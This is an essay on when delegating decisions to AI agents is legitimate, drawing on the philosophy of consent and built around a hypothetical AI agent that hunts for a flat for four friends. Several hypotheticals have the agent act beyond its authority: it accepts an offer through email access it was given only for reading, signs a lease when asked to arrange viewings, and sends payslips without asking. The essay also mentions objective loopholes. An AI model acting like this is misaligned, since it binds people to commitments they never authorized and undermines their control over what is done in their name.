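# When delegating decisions to AI agents is legitimate: the conditions of valid consent

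## Deciding for someone: control, authorization and legitimacy

Delegation to an AI agent means giving an AI system the power to decide or act for a person or an organization, within limits. People now let such systems look for products, bargain over prices, book, pay and sign. Programmers began delegating to agents early. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, showing that users delegated a task to Claude Code in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025. How well agents do such work is a separate question from what entitles an agent, or whoever set it running, to decide for the people who must live with the decision. Philosophers call the second a question of legitimacy, and they have mostly asked it about governments.

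A principal is the person or organization for whom an agent acts. The French data protection authority, CNIL, notes in *Agentic AI* (2026) that no definition of "AI agent" is universally accepted, and that an OECD report of February 2026 lists around ten. Here, the term means an AI system that pursues a goal for a principal by taking actions rather than only giving advice, because action is the important feature for questions of consent.

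### The flat search

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev want to rent a flat together. Emil would guarantee the rent, meaning he would pay if they did not. An AI agent reads the listings, writes to landlords, negotiates the rent and the terms, and may sign a lease. The number of principals it has among these five people depends on who gave it which powers.

If the system returns a ranked list and Ana writes to a landlord herself, it has advised her. If it tells the landlord that the four will take the flat from the first of the month, it has acted for them. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) makes this distinction between assistive systems, which leave action under direct human control, and agentic ones, which act on the user's behalf across extended chains of activity. The distinction depends little on how clever the system is, since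 the same software can do both.

An instruction such as "find us something near the station, not too expensive" also leaves the agent to decide what counts as near, which flats to drop, when to stop bargaining and what to tell Ana. Mittal and colleagues describe this discretion as unavoidable, because people give agents short instructions in ordinary language that leave most of the method open. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) likewise say that delegation involves not only dividing up a task but also assigning responsibility and authority, and therefore accountability for the result. In their account, the delegator may be a human or another AI system.

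### Four questions about one lease

Suppose the agent has signed a lease. People who argue about whether that was all right tend to treat four questions as one, although answering them requires different kinds of evidence.

| Question | Term | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what in fact selected this flat? | Operative control | Logs and messages; who could have stopped the signing |
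| Who had permission to select it, and from whom? | Authorization | What each person agreed to, and whether it was theirs to grant |
| Did the decision-maker have the moral standing to decide for these people? | Legitimacy | A moral argument about where such standing comes from |
| Is it a good flat for them? | Quality of the outcome | The rent, the commute, the damp |

*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026), a single-author preprint on systems with many agents, draws a similar distinction. Farzulla calls whatever procedure actually selects an outcome the "operative decision locus", and reserves "consent-holder" for a locus that the affected people have also authorized.

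A software agent can easily have control over a decision without being authorized to make it. Say Ana asks the agent only to search, and gives it access to her email so that it can read landlords' replies. It then uses the account to accept an offer. Access to the account gave it control, but nobody had authorized it to accept. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, similarly distinguishes between authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent with full power to sign that still checks with Ana every time has a lot of authority and little autonomy, while the agent that accepted the offer had little authority and a lot of autonomy.

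An agent can produce a good outcome without authorization, or a bad one with it. Suppose a former flatmate of Chloe's runs an agent that notices the group's posts and signs them up, unasked, for a better and cheaper flat than they would ever have found. The outcome is excellent, but nobody in the group appointed the agent. If instead all five had given the agent clear powers, and it had stayed within every limit but picked a flat above a bar, they could complain about its judgement but not that it lacked permission.

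People who use agents seem to feel this difference. Mittal and colleagues report a finding by Pochampally and others that users often regret delegating when an agent oversteps what they meant to authorize, even if they rate the final result as successful. This is evidence that users care about more than results, though it does not prove that their attitudes are right.

Control also differs from legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state has de facto authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule. It can have this authority without having that right. An agent could gain similar authority over the four flat-hunters if they follow its instructions about which viewings to attend and which payslips to upload out of habit. Farzulla warns against inferring consent from low resistance,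 which may mean that people agreed, but may also mean that they had no way out, that they would have suffered for objecting, or that the consequences were hidden from them. Open conflict is also an unreliable sign, since people can fight over a decision they did authorize.

An agent can have authorization without full legitimacy. Ana may authorize the agent to commit her own money and name. If it then signs for all four people, her permission covers only her and gives the agent no standing over Ben, Chloe or Dev. An action may also be legitimate without authorization. When a pipe bursts and a neighbour breaks in to close the valve, nobody authorized her, yet most people would say she was entitled to do it.

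Legitimacy is also distinct from the quality of the outcome. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Philip Pettit's view that a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can meet either condition without the other. Similarly, an AI agent can choose a good flat for someone without choosing it legitimately, or the reverse.

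### Who decides when someone else signs

Ana can sign a lease on a flat that someone else chose. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They use a small economic model to explain how the two come to be held by different people.

In the model a principal has the right to choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for her. She can spend effort on finding out what each would bring, and succeeds with probability E. Her subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability e. If she finds out, she takes her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1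 that measures how far their interests agree. If neither finds out, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. The middle term covers the cases in which she knows nothing and he knows everything. She could overrule him there, but has no reason to: his proposal is worth something to her on average, and a blind choice might land her with the very bad project. So she signs what he puts in front of her, and he has real authority without any formal authority.

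Suppose Ana studies the listings properly one time in ten (E = 0.1), the agent succeeds nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and their aims mostly agree (α = 0.8). Ana then selects the flat in 10% of cases and the agent selects it in 81%. In the remaining 9%, nobody signs anything. Not counting her effort, Ana can expect about 0.75B, compared with 0.1B for the same effort without an agent. She is far better off with the agent, even though she decides very little herself.

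Overload and urgency make this more likely, since both leave the principal less able to inform herself. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Ana is in the same position when a landlord wants an answer within the hour.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about employees, who may prefer a project because it means less work or a better career. Their result also applies to an AI agent without such wishes if the objective it pursues differs from Ana's. Tomašev and colleagues say that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but point out that designers can give a system an imperfect objective, and that a system can exploit loopholes in the objective it has.

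The company that supplies the agent may also matter. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep the formal sign-off. The vendor's training limits which recommendations the system can produce, an arrangement Park calls "stacked delegation". Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after such training, and found the trained version substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave good reason to. The tests concerned business decisions, and the evidence for closed commercial models is indirect because outsiders cannot make the same comparison. Still, if a vendor's training made an agent favour long leases, Ana would probably not know, and her instructions might not correct it.

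*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a usable test of whether a human signature amounts to a decision. Approval is substantive only when the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Ana's approval passes if she can see which flats the agent dropped and why, and has time to ask for a second viewing. It fails if all she gets is a phone notification with one photograph and a button marked "sign", even though she has full formal authority. She may also not realize what she is missing. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who tended to judge the most severe failures of delegation to be the hardest to notice. These were impressions, and the study did not measure how often users caught such failures.

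### Why consent is the usual answer

If control does not bring legitimacy, the usual candidate is consent. This is because, on a view that goes back to John Locke, adults are equally free by nature and nobody begins life under another's command. Any power over Ben must therefore come from Ben, and he gives it by consenting. Philosophers class consent as a normative power, an ability to change rights and duties by following some procedure. If Ben agrees, for example, borrowing his bicycle is permitted rather than wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who consents to an authority also takes on a duty to go along with its later directives and transfers to it some of the power to run her own affairs.

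Consent also explains why one particular decision-maker has standing to decide for someone. Many agents might search equally well, so competence does not explain why only one of them may sign for Ben. The philosopher A. John Simmons illustrates this with Amnesty International, which may not demand dues from someone who never joined, however much good the money would do.

The theory that authority rests on consent has trouble justifying the state, because hardly anyone has ever agreed to be governed. David Hume compared the citizen who remains in his country to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into the sea. The objection has much less force in a flat search, where asking five people who know one another takes a few minutes and it is hard to see what would excuse not asking them.

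Silence is a poor substitute for an explicit yes. Suppose the former flatmate's agent posts in the group chat that it will sign on Friday unless someone objects, and nobody replies. In a similar case from Lea Brilmayer, a board agrees to a meeting if the chair proposes it and nobody objects, but if a window washer makes the same proposal, the board's silence does not count as agreement. A defender of Locke can answer that where no authority exists yet, anyone may make the first proposal. That seems right for four friends with no arrangement, but it would still have to be clear to all of them that silence meant yes. For AI agents, Mateescu holds that neither passively using a system nor broadly accepting a platform's generic terms can authorize the system to act. Even an explicit yes counts only if the person was free, informed and capable enough.

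Some philosophers hold a rival view that grounds legitimacy in good results, so a decision-maker has standing if its decisions secure ends that matter enough. Others ground it in fair procedure, so a decision binds people, whatever its content, because they had an equal part in reaching it. Contractualists, such as T. M. Scanlon, whom Farzulla cites, ground it in principles that no one could reasonably reject.

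Simmons tests the appeal to results with a state that annexes its neighbour's territory uninvited and then governs it well. Most people feel that something is still wrong. Defenders of results reply that this feeling comes from the violence and injustice that real annexations bring. That reply is harder to use in the case of the uninvited agent that found the wonderful flat, because the agent hurt nobody and the four can still say that it had no right to sign the lease. The appeal to results looks stronger in the case of the burst pipe, where there was no time to ask. A fair procedure does not settle who gets a vote in the first place, so even a perfectly fair vote among the four does not make Emil liable for the rent. The appeal to principles that no one could reasonably reject could lead back to consent in ordinary cases, because one such principle may well be that people should be asked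 before anyone signs a lease in their name.

### Three consents

In the flat search, "Did they consent?" can mean three things. One is whether Ana consented to the agent acting for her. That depends on whether she gave it the power to search, bargain and perhaps sign, and with what scope (which actions, for how long and on what conditions).

The agent may also give consent on Ana's behalf. Suppose a landlord asks for permission to run a credit check, or for agreement to a clause against pets, and the agent says yes without asking Ana. Its answer can bind her only within the authority she gave it beforehand. If she told it only to search, it had no authority to agree to either request.

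Or the question may concern other affected parties, who have something at stake whether or not they use the agent. Emil is the clearest example. He has not agreed to guarantee this rent on this flat, however clearly Ana has stated her own wishes and what the agent may accept for her. If Ana set up the agent alone, Ben, Chloe and Dev have not given their consent either.

People disagree about how far this last group extends. Farzulla states as an axiom that nobody "should be bound by a commitment it did not authorize", with each party's standing weighted by its stake, and then counts everyone with a stake as someone whose authorization the decision needs. But a person can have a stake in a decision without being bound by it. A couple who wanted the same flat and lost it had a good deal at stake, but the lease does not bind them, and few people would say that the agent needed their permission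 to sign. The agent does need Emil's permission, because the guarantee would bind him.

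## What makes consent valid

In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) likened the power of consent to magic because people create and remove others' rights and duties merely by deciding to. Another legal philosopher, Larry Alexander, used the phrase "moral magic" in a companion article, and it has remained in use.

The jurist Wesley Hohfeld developed a vocabulary early in the twentieth century that helps explain consent. Ben has a claim against Dev when Dev owes him a duty, such as the duty to leave Ben's bicycle alone. Consent is a power to change such claims and duties, and people who set up an AI agent can use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Ana waives a claim when she lets the agent's provider read her email, which would otherwise invade her privacy. She confers a power when she lets the agent accept offers in her name, because the agent can then make her owe rent to a landlord.

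Consent is a normative power, which means that people can use it to change one another's duties. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people have such powers because it is good for them to have them. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, adds that consent benefits both sides, since it lets the person who gives it pursue her plans without being wronged and lets others help her without doing wrong.

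But consent removes only one kind of wrong. In Renzo's example, someone who borrows a car with the owner's permission may still act wrongly if the trip is trivial and the owner's family badly needs the car. Hurd, in *The Normative Force of Consent*, also describes a weaker view, on which consent creates no permission and only stops the person who gave it from complaining later. On that view, a landlord who rushed Emil into guaranteeing the rent might have seriously wronged him, even though Emil could no longer object. Six of the eight accounts Hurd examines treat consent as a real permission, which is the sense that matters for legitimacy.

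### A state of mind or a signal

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to consent. On the mental view, consent happens entirely in the mind, and words and signatures are only evidence of it. Hurd identifies consent with an intention that the other person act, while Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, identifies it with waiving one's objection to the act. On the behavioural view, nobody has consented until they show it outwardly. Some defenders of this view think the right behaviour is enough, while others hold a hybrid view that also requires a real decision behind it. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference work, leans towards treating consent as a communicative act because "I consented to the operation, but I didn't tell anyone" sounds odd, but it adds that most jurisdictions define legal consent as a mental state.

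Two mishaps in the flat search show where these views differ. The agent's app shows Ben a landlord's message with the buttons "view" and "accept" side by side. He means to tap "view" but hits "accept", and the app pays the landlord a £400 holding deposit. Dev has decided he is happy for landlords to see his payslips. He tells nobody, and the agent sends them anyway.

On the mental view, Ben has not consented. In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, Hurd (2005) discusses *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 American case in which a woman joined a line of immigrants waiting for smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm without realizing she would get an injection. Hurd concludes that the doctor violated her rights but had an excuse, since he had every reason to think she agreed. By the same reasoning, the landlord has taken Ben's money without his consent but is not to blame.

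Jorgensen Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, objects that this leaves well-meaning people unable to tell whether they have permission. If consent is a mental state, a surgeon risks wronging her patient even when he has signed a form, because she cannot know his mind. By contrast, someone who says "I promise" without meaning it has still promised. Jorgensen Bolinger therefore argues that a signal can give consent even when the sender did not intend it, provided that the community generally knows what the signal means and people can avoid sending it without undue difficulty. For example, a newcomer who raises her hand at a silent auction has placed a bid, unless the auctioneer can tell that she does not know the rules.

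Ben's click is a poor candidate for consent even on this view. Everyone knows what "accept" means, but a button a few millimetres from "view" is not easy to avoid. Jorgensen Bolinger also holds that where a mistake would have serious consequences, mostly for the person consenting, the recipient may not rely on a weak signal if a much stronger one is easily available. Confirming the payment on a second screen that read "Pay £400 now?" would have been a much stronger signal. If Ben had done that while thinking about dinner, he would have consented on Jorgensen Bolinger's view, though still not on Hurd's. If Chloe had picked up his phone and pressed both buttons, he would not have consented on either view, because he would have done nothing. The landlord would again be blameless, but would owe Ben the money.

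On the mental view, nobody wronged Dev, because he had waived his objection even though he said nothing. Whoever configured the agent to send payslips without asking still took a risk with his privacy. On Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability, a person does wrong by acting without the consent that the act required, and is culpable if she acts without believing that she has it. The person who configured the agent was therefore culpable without doing wrong, rather like someone who fires into a house that happens to be empty. The landlord with Ben's deposit, by contrast, did wrong but was not culpable.

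In *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, Dougherty (2019) defends the behavioural view and thinks that silence of this kind is too ambiguous to count. Alexander, Hurd and Westen had objected that he must then judge someone who acts on a person's unspoken willingness as harshly as someone who ignores a person's unwillingness. Dougherty replies that two acts can both be impermissible without being equally bad. Sending Dev's payslips when he had said nothing was wrong, but sending them against his will would have been much worse.

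Renzo takes a position between the two. He imagines a father watching on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car. The father decides at that moment to let him have it. In Renzo's view, the father has consented, but defectively, because the son was not responding to the father's decision. Defective consent prevents the main wrong but leaves something owed, such as an apology or an explanation. Dev would be in the father's position. Renzo also imagines a device that reads other people's desires without error, and points out that its owner would still have to wait for them to decide. Likewise, an agent that perfectly predicts that Dev would like the flat still lacks his permission to take it.

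An agent that asks and waits for a clear answer will usually satisfy all these views. They disagree mainly about what follows a mistake, when someone has to bear the loss. Jorgensen Bolinger's argument is strongest for the landlord, who can see only the acceptance, and much weaker for the company that put the two buttons next to each other.

### Coercion and poor options

A clear yes does not always give permission. Laitinen, in *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time*, lists competence, knowledge and voluntariness as the usual conditions of valid consent. Singh's (2022) paper on software agents, *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, gives a longer list that also includes attention and the conduct of the person who receives the consent.

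Yielding to a threat is the clearest case of involuntary agreement. The legal scholar Peter Westen holds that someone who gives in at knifepoint consents in fact, since she chose that over the alternative, but that the law should not count her consent because she was not free enough. Hurd answers that coerced consent is not consent, because it gives the attacker no right to anything. They disagree more about what to call consent than about how to treat the attacker. McJunkin (2026) notes that the law of causation similarly treats a choice made under force, coercion, fraud or mental impairment as insufficiently autonomous. Jorgensen Bolinger explains that agreement under threat fails because the person making the threat knows that it signals little about what the other person wants, and has also made the consequences of refusing too severe.

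Coercion is harder to assess when the threat comes from someone outside the agreement. Suppose Ben's current landlord unlawfully threatens to change the locks on Friday, so Ben tells his AI agent to accept any flat it can get by Thursday. Ben is acting under coercion, but the new landlord did not threaten him and has no reason to doubt the acceptance, so the new lease seems to bind him. If his current landlord had used the same threat to make him sign away his deposit, his consent would be invalid. Coercion therefore invalidates consent most clearly when the person relying on the consent is responsible for the coercion.

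Singh asks whether a desperate person's consent is valid. Poor options alone cannot invalidate consent. If they did, a patient with a burst appendix could not consent to surgery, and four people who could afford only one flat in the city could not rent it. People with few options would lose the power to improve their position by agreement, which they need more than most. Poor options do invalidate consent when the party receiving it wrongfully made those options poor, or threatens to make them worse to get a yes.

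Exploitation falls in between. A landlord learns from the agent's messages that the four must move by Friday, and adds £300 to the monthly rent. He did not cause their difficulty, and they would rather pay than sleep on friends' sofas. Their consent is probably valid, although the landlord treats them unfairly. Some will say it is invalid because they think taking advantage of desperation is a way of forcing people, and the case is close enough that the size of the increase may matter.

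### Information, capacity and attention

Nobody knows everything about what they agree to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a paper in moral philosophy, sets a minimal standard for what a person must understand to give valid consent. She must understand that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what the other party is asking her to permit. For the last of these, both parties must share an understanding of how their rights against each other will change. For example, a patient who thinks that a doctor asking to "draw" his blood wants to sketch it has not consented to a needle.

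The paper's harder case concerns Vincent, who agrees to let his doctor take a sample of muscle with a needle. The consent form accurately describes the needle, and the doctor offers to show it to him. He does not look, and imagines the thin kind used for blood tests. The real one is so wide that he would have refused had he known. According to the paper, the doctor plausibly did nothing wrong if she had no reason to suspect his mistake. That does not settle whether Vincent's consent was valid, because "needle" covers both the thin one he imagined and the wide one she used. On the paper's account, validity depends on what the two of them successfully communicated in that setting, including anything they conveyed without saying it.

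Chloe could make a similar mistake if the agent asks whether a landlord may run a credit check. Only some credit checks leave a mark that lenders can see. If she assumes this one won't, and the setting gives her good reason to, her consent does not cover a check that does.

A more demanding standard, which Laitinen takes from the philosopher Kent Hurtig, requires sufficient knowledge of all the relevant facts, including the purpose, the possible benefits and the risks. It protects people better, but it would invalidate many ordinary agreements. Even under the minimal standard, someone who appoints an agent has to know a good deal. Ana has to know whether "find us a flat" includes signing for one, because her consent sets the limits of what the agent may do.

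Capacity means having mature enough faculties and not being, for example, drunk, severely depressed or in great pain. Incapacity is difficult to tell from bad judgement. Hurtig imagines a man who agrees to a large facial tattoo that will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent, and that he will enjoy only briefly. Hurtig argues that if the man does not know these facts, his consent fails for lack of knowledge, and if he knows them and agrees anyway, he is too irrational to consent. Consent would then be valid only where there was already no decisive reason against the act, and it would never change what anyone ought to do.

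Laitinen replies with the example of a good tattoo, which a friend offers as a favour and which would improve the person's life. The friend still may not apply it until the person agrees, so the agreement changes what the friend ought to do. This reply leaves some doubt about whether the man with the ugly tattoo gave valid consent, but there is a practical reason to count it. If Dev knowingly picks a damp, overpriced room above a nightclub, an agent that treats his choice as proof of incapacity takes over a decision that belongs to him.

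Attention is a separate requirement, since a capable and informed person may still agree without thinking. Suppose the agent sends Ana forty trivial approval requests in a day, and she taps through them and then through a forty-first, which authorizes it to pay a deposit. Jorgensen Bolinger holds that someone who tells a flatmate to take the car for the weekend cannot complain later that she was not really thinking about it. Ana's case differs because the flatmate did not cause the owner's inattention, whereas forty trivial requests would wear down almost anyone's attention. If the provider knows that people tap through its requests without reading them, it also has evidence that the forty-first tap means very little.

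### Honesty and domination

Consent fails if the person who benefits from it obtained it by deceit. A landlord who invents a rival bidder cannot rely on the higher offer he gets. Half-truths are harder to judge, such as a listing that says "bills included" when they are included only for the first three months. The landlord has stated nothing false, but he has misled the group, and Singh's criterion of honesty forbids misleading people, whether by lies or by careful wording. If the group had assumed on their own that heating was free, the landlord would have met the honesty condition, and only the information condition would be in question.

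The person who gives consent can mislead people too. Renzo argues that someone who intentionally makes others believe they have permission forfeits the right that the permission would have waived. If Ben tells the group and the agent that he agrees, while privately keeping the option of denying it, he cannot later accuse them of acting without his consent.

Domination can invalidate consent even without a threat or a lie. Suppose Chloe's boss owns one of the flats and kindly remarks that he would love to have her as a tenant. She does not know how refusing would affect her job, and he knows that she does not know. Jorgensen Bolinger holds that when the power of the person receiving consent makes refusing especially burdensome, accepting cannot communicate consent, and that in some settings no signal could. This view protects Chloe if she is afraid. But if she loves the flat and is not afraid,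 it seems to deny her something she wants because of a power her boss does not plan to use. On the mental view, her enthusiasm would be enough. A practical answer is to make refusing less risky, for instance by having a letting agency handle the applications so that her boss never learns who declined.

### Nine criteria and what software can observe

Singh collects nine criteria and groups them using the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a communication can be judged separately on whether it is objectively true, subjectively sincere, and practically justified in its social setting. Singh hopes to end the dispute between the mental and behavioural views by treating an outward act and an inward intention as answers to different questions about the same consent. The last column of the table, which is not Singh's, gives a rough estimate of what ordinary software could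 find out from messages, documents and logs.

| Criterion | Meaning | Group | Can software observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Others can observe the consent | Objective | Yes, a click or message leaves a record |
| Free will | Nobody coerces the person | Objective | Rarely, unless someone puts a threat in writing |
| Truth | The person's beliefs are true and complete | Objective or subjective | Partly: it can check facts, but has to ask about beliefs |
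| Capacity | The person is mentally fit | Subjective | Rarely; erratic messages are a weak hint |
| Cognition | The person believes and intends what the consent expresses | Subjective | No, a slip and a decision produce the same click |
| Attention | The person is using her mental faculties | Subjective | Partly, from time on the screen or answers to questions |
| Statutes | The person meets legal criteria such as age | Practical | Yes, with reliable documents |
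| Power | The recipient does not subjugate the person | Practical | Partly: it can learn who employs whom, but not who is afraid |
| Honesty | The recipient does not mislead the person | Practical | Partly, by comparing statements with records |

Truth has two entries because Singh classifies it inconsistently. In the paper, Singh treats true beliefs as part of subjective validity, but the slides for the conference talk list truth as objective. The slip is understandable, since the criterion concerns both what a person believes and what is true.

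On this estimate, software can observe visibility and legal criteria fairly directly but has to infer or guess the rest. A log showing that Ana pressed "accept" at 14:02 proves that there was a visible act and very little else. An agent can get better evidence by asking better questions. Having her type in the monthly rent before it signs would reveal more about her attention and beliefs than timing how long she looked at the screen, but it would not reveal whether somebody was standing behind her.

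Singh also points out in the slides that online consent goes to the person or organization behind the software, even though the user appears to be consenting to the software itself. Checking whether the recipient was honest and did not dominate the user therefore means examining the company that wrote the consent screen.

### Clicking "accept" on standard terms

Most consent to software is what privacy scholars call "notice and choice", which Singh traces to Alan Westin's 1967 work. A company discloses what it will do with people's information and asks them to agree. This is easy to implement and has spread to software licences, website tracking and social media. But there is a case against treating a click as valid consent.

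1. A person validly consents to a term only if she understands, at least roughly, which of her rights it changes.
2. Few people read standard terms, and those who do are badly placed to work out how a company will share, analyse and combine their information.
3. So most people who click "accept" do not understand which of their rights the terms change.
4. A person also consents validly only if she could refuse without undue cost.
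5. Companies do not negotiate these terms, and refusing them can mean losing a service that the person needs.
6. So many people who click could not refuse without undue cost.
7. For most people, then, the click fails one condition or the other, and often both.

The claims about understanding are stronger than those about refusal. Singh reports a criticism by the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum that notice and choice hides the contexts between which information travels. Ana uploads her payslips so that landlords can see them, and has no reason to think of insurers or advertisers. The strength of the claims about refusal depends on the market. A shop that refuses to haggle over the price of bread does not coerce its customers, and Ana can search for flats without an agent. The claims about refusal are stronger where every provider offers the same terms, or where landlords answer only applicants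 who use a particular service.

The best objection to the first premise is that people may reasonably choose not to read the terms. Reading every set of terms would take up much of a person's life and rarely change what she did. Someone who knows that terms exist, could read them, and decides that her time is worth more has made a choice about risk. Vincent made one too, since he could have looked at the needle. Requiring him to study it first, or Ana to read forty pages, would be a strange way to respect their freedom. The click also meets Jorgensen Bolinger's conditions reasonably well, since everyone knows what it signifies and can usually avoid it easily.

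This reply works for terms that people expect. Someone who skips the small print accepts the risk of some disadvantageous clauses, much as a person who orders the dish of the day accepts that she may not like it. But someone who skips the small print accepts only the risks they have reason to expect. They do not agree to a surprising and serious clause, especially if the company that wrote it knows that almost nobody will see it. The company then has evidence that the click does not express agreement to that clause.

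Suppose clause 31 of the provider's terms allows the agent to sign leases on the user's behalf, and Ana clicked "accept" to search for a flat. Her click probably permits the provider to store her search history. It does not authorize the agent to sign a lease, for much the same reason Mateescu rejects generic terms as a source of authority. A mistake could cost Ana a year's rent, and the provider could easily have obtained a stronger signal of consent by asking her on a separate screen whether the agent may sign. Even if she had said yes, she would not have known which flat she was agreeing to.

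## Consenting to a decision-maker instead of a decision

Ana does not know which flat the agent will choose, and she would have little need for the agent if she did. But valid consent requires some understanding of what she is permitting, so the delegation is legitimate only if she can give informed consent to a choice without knowing what it will be. She may instead need to know the outcomes the agent might produce, the rule it follows, or its competence and limits.

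### What Ana has to know

If Ana had to know the actual outcome before consenting, she could never delegate. Under a looser requirement, she needs to know only the range of possible outcomes, especially the worst. If the agent may accept a lease of at most twelve months at no more than £2,400 a month, the worst case is a year in a bad flat for £28,800. Ana needs to know the agent's limits to work this out and decide whether to risk it.

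If Ana knows the agent's rule, and it is "take the cheapest flat within twenty minutes' walk of the station", she has made the decision herself and left the agent to look up the answer. No one can write down a rule like this for an agent built on a language model. Ana's instruction and the vendor's training together guide it, and she has little chance of inspecting the training. Even a rule she knew in full could produce a result that surprised her, such as a flat above a bar. She can still reasonably expect to know what the agent is trying to achieve, since an agent that favoured flats for reasons she had no cause to suspect would be misleading her.

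People who appoint a solicitor or a letting agent mostly know about the agent's competence and the limits on what the agent may do. The minimal standard of understanding described in the previous section covers those limits, because it requires a person to know which of her rights will change. Ana meets this standard if she knows that the agent can commit her to a lease, up to what rent, and until when.

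Competence is different, because someone can validly hire a cousin who has never painted to decorate her house if she knows he has no experience. Ana can likewise choose a mediocre agent, but her consent fails if the provider tells her that it reads leases reliably when it often misses break clauses. She also needs to know more about the agent's competence as she gives it more power, because a poor shortlist wastes an afternoon, while a badly chosen lease could cost her a year's rent.

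Valid consent therefore most plausibly requires knowing the limits on what the agent may choose and having honest information about its competence. Ana may still end up with a flat she would never have picked herself, but if it is within those limits, she consented to the agent choosing it.

### Her intention or her words

Limits help only if they are clear. Suppose Ana types, "Find us a place near the station and get it sorted by Friday." She means for the agent to arrange viewings, but on Thursday it signs a lease.

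Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions they permit by giving it. An entry with the same title gives the example of a woman who lets one person into her home. She has not thereby permitted anyone else to enter, or permitted that person to kiss her. The scope of consent is harder to identify in Ana's message than in this example, and Dougherty compares three principles for identifying it.

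Under the Permissive Intention Principle, Ana permits only what she intends to permit, so the lease would fall outside her consent whatever her words suggested. The argument for this principle appeals to autonomy, since controlling whether one consents is worth little without also controlling what one consents to. A second principle requires successful communication, so the agent has permission for an act only if Ana intended to permit it and the agent correctly understood this. The lease falls outside her consent under this principle too.

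Dougherty rejects both. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates why with an invitation to a summer house. The owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the guest has a Labrador. The guest may bring the Labrador, even if the owner privately wanted no Labradors. Similarly, if Ana writes "take Flat 3" while picturing the sunny flat she viewed, which was Flat 4, she has permitted the agent to take Flat 3.

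In place of intention, Dougherty proposes a Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out in full. Applied to Ana, an act falls within her consent at a given time if and only if:

1. she is giving consent then, or gave it earlier and has not revoked it;
2. the reliable evidence already available sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her words to cover that act; and
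3. the reliable evidence that would be available after proper enquiries sufficiently supports it too.

Evidence is reliable when both sides must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include conventions, earlier exchanges and what the recipient knows about the person. How much is enough depends partly on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. "Get it sorted" is decent evidence that Ana wants viewings booked, but poor evidence that she wants to owe a year's rent. The agent could also have sent her a one-line message to ask. If she had viewed a flat that morning and written "yes, that one, get it sorted", the evidence that she wanted the agent to sign would be much stronger.

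Ichikawa objects that Dougherty treats a duty to be careful as a condition of consent. He imagines telling a friend that she may use his garden, just as a passing train drowns out his words. She sees him nod, and later invites people round without checking what he said. Ichikawa thinks she had permission but was reckless not to check, whereas on Dougherty's view she had no permission because her evidence was too weak. The same disagreement arises if Ana did mean the agent to sign the lease. Dougherty's principle would let her disown it even though she had privately wanted it, which seems to favour her too much.

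Ichikawa also points out an odd consequence of the principle. A doctor who hears a patient agree in faltering English may lack consent to a biopsy, then gain it by studying how the patient speaks, although the patient has done nothing in the meantime. An agent with access to Ana's email could likewise gain new powers by finding old messages in which she sounded keen. Woodard raises a more practical worry, that the principle requires people to weigh conventions, context, personality and stakes, and two people in a dispute will often weigh them differently.

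These objections give good reason to doubt that evidence *constitutes* permission, but they weaken the principle much less as a guide for agents. Software can learn what Ana intends only from what she writes and does, and Dougherty and Ichikawa would both want it to ask before signing.

### Mateescu's five conditions

Even a well-understood permission may not be enough if it covers a long series of decisions. Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation, drawn from research on organizations, automation and trust. Mateescu uses "legitimate" to mean compatible with human agency over time, which is broader than being based on valid consent. The last column of the table contains an assessment of how each condition bears on consent.

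| Condition | What it requires | Bearing on valid consent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The user decides what to delegate and on what terms, and can change or revoke this | This is the consent itself |
| Bounded scope | Clear limits on what the system may do alone | Necessary, though the limits may be wide |
| Intelligible oversight | The user can reconstruct what the system did, why, and under what authority | Necessary for consent to continue, not to begin |
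| Contestability | The user can interrupt, revise and refuse | Necessary for stopping future acts; undoing past ones is a separate good |
| Preservation of practical capacities | Repeated delegation leaves the user able to supervise and judge | A separate good that may affect later consent |

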